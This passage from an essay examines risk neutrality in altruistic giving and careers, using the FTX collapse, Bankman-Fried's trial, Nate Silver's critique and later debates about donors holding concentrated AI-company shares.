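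Christiano had explained the problem in 2013. Each extra dollar from a small donor seems to do as much good as the last, because one small donor hardly affects the total available to a cause. But people give roughly in proportion to their income, so when markets do 10% better, a cause can expect about 10% more money, however many donors it has. A donor who invests like everyone else will therefore have more money when charities are already well funded and less when they are short.

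The same year, Tomasik gave the example of a charity that prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million, and 0.9 units per dollar beyond that. The charity expects to receive $110 million, so a small donor's dollar prevents 0.9 units. If a crash reduces its income to $90 million, the same dollar prevents a full unit. Donations did fall in the last financial crisis. In 2008 and 2009, gifts to Yale dropped by 28% while the market dropped by 38%.

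Tomasik and Christiano both argued that a donor's small size is not enough to justify risk neutrality about money, but neither concluded that altruists should invest like everyone else. Tomasik doubted the effect was large. Christiano thought that returns to most causes diminished more slowly than in the logarithmic model, and that shares paid enough extra to justify their risk. He also suspected that other altruists invested too cautiously, which left room for a few to take more risk.

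In July 2023, the economist Philip Trammell made a more sceptical argument in *Against much financial risk tolerance*. He assumed risk neutrality about impact throughout, so someone who accepts Cowen's coin flip could still agree with him. He asked readers to imagine a billionaire who wants 60% of his money in shares and 40% in bonds, and divides it among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them follow that plan, the last should too, and should not put her million dollars entirely in shares just because it is such a small part of the total.

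Trammell kept part of Shulman's case for founders. Some of a startup's risk is unrelated to the rest of the economy, and small donors should mind that risk much less than other people do, so they should be unusually willing to found startups. But startups also tend to rise and fall with the market, more sharply than established companies do, so other donors to the same causes should invest more cautiously to compensate.

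The movement's wealth fell in 2022. FTX failed, cryptocurrencies crashed, and shares fell sharply in Meta and Asana, the two companies behind the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. Trammell wrote that an endowment in safe bonds would not have lost value. A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* pointed out that US government bonds as a whole lost about 13% that year, so only cash or very short-term bonds would have been safe.

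The main dispute was over how quickly returns diminish. Trammell found no good public estimate for effective altruist causes as a whole, and no strong reason to assume that returns diminish much more slowly for giving than for personal spending. Peter Favaloro, who worked on the question at Open Philanthropy, disagreed, arguing that a household may gain less from each extra dollar, but a donor with more money can move on to other households, regions and causes. Open Philanthropy had estimated that each 10% increase in annual spending on GiveWell's top charities lowers the value of a further dollar by only about 3.8%. That corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.38, compared with 1 for logarithmic returns.

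The choice between $1 billion and $15 billion is very sensitive to this number. Repeating the earlier illustration with other coefficients gives these results:

| Risk-aversion coefficient | The gamble wins if other money in the field exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.38 | about $2.4 billion |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | about $11.5 billion |
| 2 | $27 billion |

Favaloro's figure would support Yagudin's position, but it comes from global health, where a donor can always pay for more of the same treatments, so it is weak evidence about the niche causes that Bankman-Fried preferred. Trammell also objected that the estimate holds other people's spending fixed. In a global slump, poor households, governments and other donors all have less, so each dollar given would matter more than the estimate implies. Favaloro replied that foreign aid and subsistence farming hardly follow the stock market from year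 to year, and that this correction would not raise the figure above one.

Favaloro and Trammell largely agreed on what to do, and both were generally cautious about investment risk. Trammell conceded that being able to move between causes mattered more than he had first thought, but he did not think it clearly outweighed the other considerations. His best guess, with wide uncertainty, was that effective altruist donors should take about as much investment risk as other foundations with broad aims, which is only slightly more than individuals take when investing for themselves.

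### Outcomes worse than zero

In the choice between $1 billion and $15 billion, losing means donating nothing. A funder who already supports organisations can do worse than donate nothing, because people take jobs, sign leases and turn down other work in expectation of the money, and their projects may be left half-finished if it disappears. Wiblin thought this risk mattered at least as much as how quickly returns diminish. Yglesias had been nervous for people making plans based on Bankman-Fried's promises. Trammell made a similar point about investment. A charity that loses funding has to pay to move to a smaller office, and some of its staff have to go through the disruption of changing jobs, so a steady income is worth more than an erratic one with the same average.

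One commenter on Wiblin's post explained that bankruptcy makes the mistake easy to miss because it limits what a business owner can lose, while any further losses fall on creditors. Someone thinking only about their own finances can ignore those further losses, but someone who claims to care about everyone equally has to count them.

The harm also reached causes that had never depended on FTX for money. Yglesias thought Bankman-Fried had left many of his causes worse off than if he had never funded them. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress for pandemic preparedness, and Yglesias feared the whole idea would become "radioactive". Wiblin regretted not asking Bankman-Fried about a 2018 80,000 Hours article on people who accidentally make things worse while trying to do good. Wiblin had thought of aiming high and avoiding harm as more separate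 than they were.

### Did the advice encourage him?

Soon after the collapse, Vipul Naik argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that at least part of Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk came from effective altruism, particularly from people at 80,000 Hours. He cited the Stanford talk, the interview with Wiblin and Todd's article on ambition. He wrote that the backup plans in Todd's article protected the reader but not the customers, employees or charities who might come to depend on the reader.

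Naik argued that founders usually become more careful as their companies grow, because they have more to lose personally and become attached to what they have built. Customers, employees and regulators also tend to push for caution, though investors with many other holdings may want more risk. Naik thought Bankman-Fried's beliefs had weakened his personal motives for caution. If each extra dollar does as much good at any scale, a favourable bet with a $5 billion company may feel much like one with a $5 million company. Naik suggested that without the encouragement to earn and to think big, Bankman-Fried might have stayed at Jane Street, or given away his early profits from Alameda and stopped there.

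Bankman-Fried's own statements support the claim that effective altruism shaped his career and his reasoning about risk. Its influence on FTX's later decisions is harder to judge, because nobody can know what he would have done without it, and many people heard the same advice without gambling everything. Naik said that events had not refuted the basic arguments about expected value. He also did not blame effective altruism for the deception, and thought it encouraged honesty more than most groups do.

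Others worried about learning too much from one disaster. Vox had called the movement's culture "deeply immature and myopic" and said it should become "much more risk-averse", as older philanthropic institutions were. In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* (2022), the philosopher Richard Chappell agreed that too much distrust of established institutions could lead to failures of oversight like FTX's, but thought the article then drew mistaken conclusions. Kaufman rejected the claim that the fraud had been obvious from the start, since professional investors had missed it too. A commenter on *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* recalled that most people in crypto and finance had considered FTX secure and respectable.

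The risk of an ordinary bankruptcy was easier to see than the fraud. Sam Bankman-Fried had publicly defended betting his whole fortune double-or-nothing, which gave the people he funded fair warning that they might lose their income. Better financial oversight would address the fraud without requiring anyone to choose a safer career. Leaving a secure job for a research project with a 10% chance of success, using savings and a grant from an informed funder, is very different from running an exchange that spends its customers' deposits.

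### What 80,000 Hours changed

After Bankman-Fried's indictment, 80,000 Hours published a list of changes to its website. It regretted featuring him as a positive example but stood by the vast majority of its advice.

| Subject | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | More prominent warnings about harm, and more emphasis on limiting downsides for oneself and the world before seeking upsides | Many people still underrate ambition in doing good |
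| Earning to give | Bankman-Fried became a negative example, with more about harm and corruption and more scepticism about very ambitious plans | It can still do good with the right safeguards |
| Maximising | "More good" often replaced "the most good", with more about character and against doing things that seem very wrong by ordinary standards | Helping more individuals is better than helping fewer |
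| Power | More about governance and accountability for influential people | Gaining influence remained a way to do more good |
| Effective altruism | Slightly less emphasis on getting involved | 80,000 Hours still encouraged people to join |
| Founding new projects | No longer among the top recommended paths | Still listed as high-impact, but especially competitive |

80,000 Hours made the last change partly because FTX's collapse had left less funding for new projects. It also began to more carefully vet the people it used as examples. Its staff did not agree on every detail, but generally thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's "naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. Their view is close to Naik's, though they put more weight on Bankman-Fried's unusual willingness to follow the idea to its conclusion.

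Todd went further in *My updates after FTX*, suggesting that the movement should be less welcoming to people who proudly call themselves utilitarians, because they were more likely to have dangerous traits. A commenter objected that caring about everyone's long-run wellbeing had not caused the bad behaviour, and that ambition and callousness were better warning signs. The greater emphasis on limiting harm to the world was the more useful change for someone choosing a career.

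The list barely covered the mistake about diminishing returns that Yglesias had criticised and Wiblin had corrected in his own post. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), written in the month after the collapse, had rejected the underlying reasoning before 80,000 Hours made these changes. It quoted an 80,000 Hours article on why caution makes sense for personal goals, and objected to carrying risk neutrality over to charity. It warned that repeatedly betting everything almost always ends in ruin. That warning is a good objection to how Bankman-Fried bet a fortune, but a much weaker one to a single career choice with a 10% chance of success. 80,000 Hours continued to recommend such choices, provided people limited the possible harm first.

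## Nate Silver's critique and the debate since 2024

On 28 March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud and conspiracy. In explaining the sentence, Kaplan cited a coin flip much like the one Cowen had proposed on his podcast. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*), and Bankman-Fried has asked the Supreme Court to review it (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

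### The coin flip in court

Kaplan had heard about the bet from Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive and Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend, who testified in October 2023. According to The Block's *Inside the trial*, she said Bankman-Fried had called himself "truly risk neutral" and had said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it "more than twice as good". Weiss (2023) reported the bet as a 50% chance of a world exactly twice as good, but a risk-neutral person would be indifferent between taking and refusing that bet. Bankman-Fried had never told Cowen outright that he would take such a bet, but if Ellison remembered correctly, he said so in private.

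Ellison also described smaller bets. Bankman-Fried had talked about being willing to lose $10 million on a coin flip if he could win more than $10 million (Michigan Public, 2023). In 2021 he wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into startups, and he went ahead after Ellison warned him that borrowing so much for this would be incredibly risky. A rich man can bet $10 million of his own money on a coin flip, but Alameda's lenders shared the risk of the startup bets. She also testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarianism (Fortune, 2023), though that belief doesn't follow from risk neutrality.

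At the sentencing, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, said his client acted without malice: "He makes decisions with math in his head." The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, replied that this was the problem, because Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it. Judge Kaplan seemed to agree. *It haunts me every day* (Axios, 2024) quotes him calling the thinking behind the coin flip "a leitmotif of my judgement of this entire case", which he used to explain why the sentence had to deter Bankman-Fried in particular. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported Kaplan's view that Bankman-Fried had weighed the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains.

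The coin flip probably did not determine the length of the prison sentence. White reported in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* that Kaplan put the offence at level 60 on a scale that stops at 43, mainly because of the size of the losses and the way Bankman-Fried committed and covered up the fraud. The coin flip was relevant to the risk that he would offend again, but so were his persistence and his talent for publicity.

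The defence also argued that nobody had lost anything, since customers might get their money back. Some of Alameda's investments had done well, including a $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic that was worth an estimated $1.4 billion by the sentencing. Kaplan answered that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins gets no discount on his sentence for repaying his victims. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the appeals court reasoned similarly, holding that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however sure he was that he could return it.

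Cowen's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* quotes Kaplan's remarks beside the original podcast exchange, with no comment beyond the title. The title is sound advice for a defendant, but the statements on the podcast gave everyone else a useful warning.

### Did he mean it?

Nate Silver, who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and used to play poker for a living, describes a culture he calls "the River" in his book *On the Edge* (2024). It is made up of gamblers, traders, technology founders and effective altruists, who share a habit of thinking in expected value. Silver discussed the book with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2024.

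Silver had spoken to Bankman-Fried five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy. In Silver's account, Bankman-Fried consistently held that anyone who did not take enough risk to destroy themselves was not maximising expected value. Silver told Wiblin that he would not have wanted someone who talked like that as a major funder of the movement. He misremembered Cowen's coin flip as 50/50 with a win slightly better than double, whereas Cowen had offered 51/49 and an exact doubling. The difference hardly matters, since ten rounds would almost certainly end in ruin in either version.

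Wiblin had assumed the remark was something philosophers say but nobody would act on. He could not see why Bankman-Fried would risk ruin for a trillion dollars when the fields he cared about would struggle to absorb $10 billion. Yet in 2022 Wiblin had called a $10 billion double-or-nothing bet "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried could easily have concluded that his own view was fairly ordinary.

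I think Silver has the stronger argument, since Ellison heard much the same thing at work. But Bankman-Fried did not follow the view fully. In his 2020 thread about the Kelly criterion, he stopped short of staking everything.

### "A pretty bad EV maximiser"

Wiblin asked whether Bankman-Fried's obsession with expected value (EV) should make people think less of the concept. Silver replied that Bankman-Fried had been "a pretty bad EV maximiser". Silver thought the rational policy was to maximise expected returns while keeping the risk of ruin very low. Elon Musk, for instance, could pay about $50 billion for Twitter because even a terrible purchase would not bankrupt him. Bankman-Fried ignored that limit on risk. He also assumed that his second $100 billion would do as much good as his first, which Wiblin now called "crazy on any view".

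Silver's rule against risking ruin is a good one for most people, but maximising expected value does not require it. So ignoring ruin does not by itself mean Bankman-Fried was bad at maximising expected value. He may have been maximising the wrong thing, money, when he claimed that his goal was to do good.

Bankman-Fried's decisions about the trial are better evidence of poor judgement. A few months before it began, Silver asked whether he would accept a hypothetical plea deal with a two-year sentence, and Bankman-Fried said he would have to think about it. If conviction meant 25 years and acquittal meant none, someone who only wanted to minimise expected time in prison would accept the deal unless the chance of conviction was below 8%. A lawyer Silver interviewed thought the government "had him dead to rights".

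Silver also guessed that testifying had added another 10 or 15 years to Bankman-Fried's sentence, which is hard to check. Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried had lied on the stand, but said his earlier witness tampering was enough to justify the same increase in the offence level, which was already far above the top of the scale. If the testimony lengthened the sentence, it did so by shaping Kaplan's opinion of him.

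Silver also wondered whether Bankman-Fried had an urge to destroy himself. Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda with him and left before FTX existed, told Silver that Bankman-Fried had said prison didn't seem so bad, because he felt little pleasure anyway. This is one person's memory of a private remark, and it proves little about why he took customers' money. But it does show a gap in the usual career advice, which relies heavily on people protecting their own savings, health and freedom. That advice does little to protect someone who cares little about losing those things, or the people around them.

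### Winners' tilt

Poker players say that someone is "on tilt" when emotion makes them play worse. Silver thinks winning can cause tilt just as dangerous as the kind people usually associate with losing, when a player chases losses or becomes too timid. Someone who wins a couple of unpopular bets gets rich and proves the doubters wrong at the same time, a combination he compared to a drug cocktail. They then take bigger risks to recover the feeling, and instant approval on social media makes this worse.

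It is a mistake to treat a win as proof of judgement. Silver's example was a World Series of Poker tournament with 10,000 entrants. The best player in the world might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, ten times the average, so the result is still mostly luck. If 100 of the entrants were that good, together they would have only a 10% chance of producing the champion. The other 90% of the time, a weaker player would win and might take the victory as proof of being the best.

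Wiblin found this disturbing because the most powerful people at any time tend to have just had a long run of unlikely successes. It is also a serious problem for risk neutrality in careers, because the policy depends on honest probability estimates. People are most likely to overestimate their chances when they have just acquired the most money and influence to bet with.

Winners' tilt may have made Bankman-Fried worse, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Mac Aulay considered him a liability at Alameda before his largest successes.

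### What went wrong with the calculation

Wiblin considered three explanations. Expected value might be the wrong way to weigh risks even in theory, though he did not want to go that far. It might be right in theory but dangerous in practice because people calculate it badly. Or Bankman-Fried might have used the wrong values in his calculations, giving no weight to the fact that he was stealing.

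Silver's gambling experience supports the worry about applying risk neutrality in practice. He said that once people have taken the easy opportunities, they compete for ever smaller advantages, and a slight error in the model can turn a good bet into a bad one. With Cowen's coin, overestimating the chance of winning by two percentage points would turn the expected gain into a loss of the same size. Wiblin concluded that expected value should be considered alongside common sense, rules of thumb and other people's opinions. Using these other guides as well would help protect against honest mistakes.

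It would help less with theft, and adding a penalty for stealing to the calculation wouldn't help much either. If theft counts as a loss of 1,000 units of good, an expected gain of 1,001 units still justifies it, and someone on a winning streak can easily imagine a gain that large. Roos had made the same point in court. A firm rule against taking other people's money avoids the problem because no estimate of the benefits can override it. Silver said he was more sympathetic to rule utilitarianism, which judges actions by rules that tend to produce good results, and Wiblin hoped effective altruism could keep the concern for helping people and "add in also that you can't steal".

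### The comparison with Sam Altman

Silver's book compares Bankman-Fried with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman told Silver in a mid-2022 interview that AI might go catastrophically wrong but could also end global poverty and extend human life, so the risk was worth taking. Silver doubted that Altman would flip Cowen's coin at 50/50, though one of Silver's sources thought Altman might at 90/10.

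Those odds are far better, but the stakes are the same. A person who is risk-neutral about impact would take a 90/10 flip if winning made the world just over 11% better. A 10% chance of killing everyone would still mean 800 million deaths on average.

Silver distinguished Altman from Bankman-Fried mainly by saying that Altman made better bets. Wiblin pointed out that this was a difference in judgement, and looked for differences in how the two men treated the people at risk. Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe, so they had no reason to withdraw it or ask regulators to step in. Altman had said publicly that AI could kill everyone, which gave others a chance to object. FTX's customers also stood to lose their deposits without sharing in Alameda's profits, whereas nearly everyone would benefit if AI went well, even if Altman benefited more than most.

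The point about disclosure is the stronger of the two, and Silver agreed with it. But telling people about a risk doesn't mean they have agreed to it. An FTX customer who learned the truth in time could have withdrawn their money, but someone who objects to the risks of AI can't opt out and has to rely on governments to act for them. Sharing the gains has a similar limit, because a person may reasonably refuse to gamble with their life even if winning would make them much richer.

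### Fortunes in a single company

By 2026, AI had also revived the question of how much risk donors should take with their money. Many employees of the leading AI companies held most of their wealth in their employer's shares and meant to give much of it away. Some could not sell freely, but when Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell that April, so many kept their shares that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. Investors later valued the company at $965 billion, so keeping the shares had paid off. In July, chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

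Most of the roughly 26,000 American shares traded since 1926 earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills, and 4% of companies produced the whole market's net gain. As with Shulman's founders, the average result can be high even when the typical one is poor. But many of these donors, unlike the founders, support the same causes with shares in the same company or industry.

An extreme example shows why that matters. Suppose a cause's donors have $10 billion in total, all in one company, and the shares are equally likely to triple or to lose 90% of their value, for an average gain of 55%. A small donor to the cause, who holds the same shares, can keep them or sell. With logarithmic returns, a dollar in cash will do about five times as much good on average as a dollar left in the shares, because the cash keeps its value if the other donors' wealth falls to $1 billion. Even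 with the much slower diminishing returns that Open Philanthropy estimated for global health, the cash does about 38% more good. Real donors' holdings are less concentrated than this and the odds are unknown, but a small donor cannot assume that risk neutrality about impact means keeping the shares.

Some of these donors are far more cautious when they give the money away, and support only charities with evidence from randomised trials. One proposal is to reverse this by diversifying the wealth and taking more risk with the grants. A donor might put 70% into well-proven charities, 20% to 30% into funds that back riskier projects, and up to 10% directly into long shots. If each risky grant has an independent 4% chance of a big success, five grants have an 82% chance of producing none, compared with less than 2% for a fund that makes a hundred.

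A small, risk-neutral donor can fairly ask why they should give anything to safer charities if risky grants do more good on average, because five of their grants add as much expected good as any five made by a large fund. Spreading the money matters if a run of failures would make the donor give up, or if the donor gives enough to exhaust the best opportunities.

### Ambition again

Calls for ambition have also returned. MacAskill has said again that people systematically aim too low for the scale of the world's problems. Others have cited Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, as an example of how hard altruists should work. They also warn about burnout and admit that a thousand founders fail for each one like him.

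Nvidia nearly went bankrupt three times. Huang's co-founder Curtis Priem sold his shares early and is on course to give away about $500 million. Had he kept them, they would be worth almost $100 billion. Suppose he could have either donated $500 million for certain or taken a chance of donating $100 billion, to causes that already had $20 billion. He should have taken any chance above 0.5% if returns were constant, or above about 1.4% if they were logarithmic. Diminishing returns make less difference here than one might expect because the possible donation is so large. It is harder to know whether the chance was 5% or 0.05%, and Nvidia's success makes it tempting to guess too high.

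Critics of the new enthusiasm mostly accept that altruists should work hard on important problems. They worry that young readers will remember the heroic examples, forget the warnings, and adopt the simple-minded maximising that people blamed after FTX. Big problems also need trust and cooperation, which stories about relentless individuals tend to leave out. Good judgement may be scarcer than ambition, particularly in fields where it is hard to tell whether a project helps or harms. Some early employees of AI companies, for example, joined to make the technology safer but may have helped to speed it up.

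Another objection is that starting a company may not raise expected donations nearly tenfold for someone who already has a good job. Shulman found something similar in 2012 after accounting for startups that never raised venture capital. Choosing a better field to specialise in may increase a person's donations more reliably than taking more risk in their current field.
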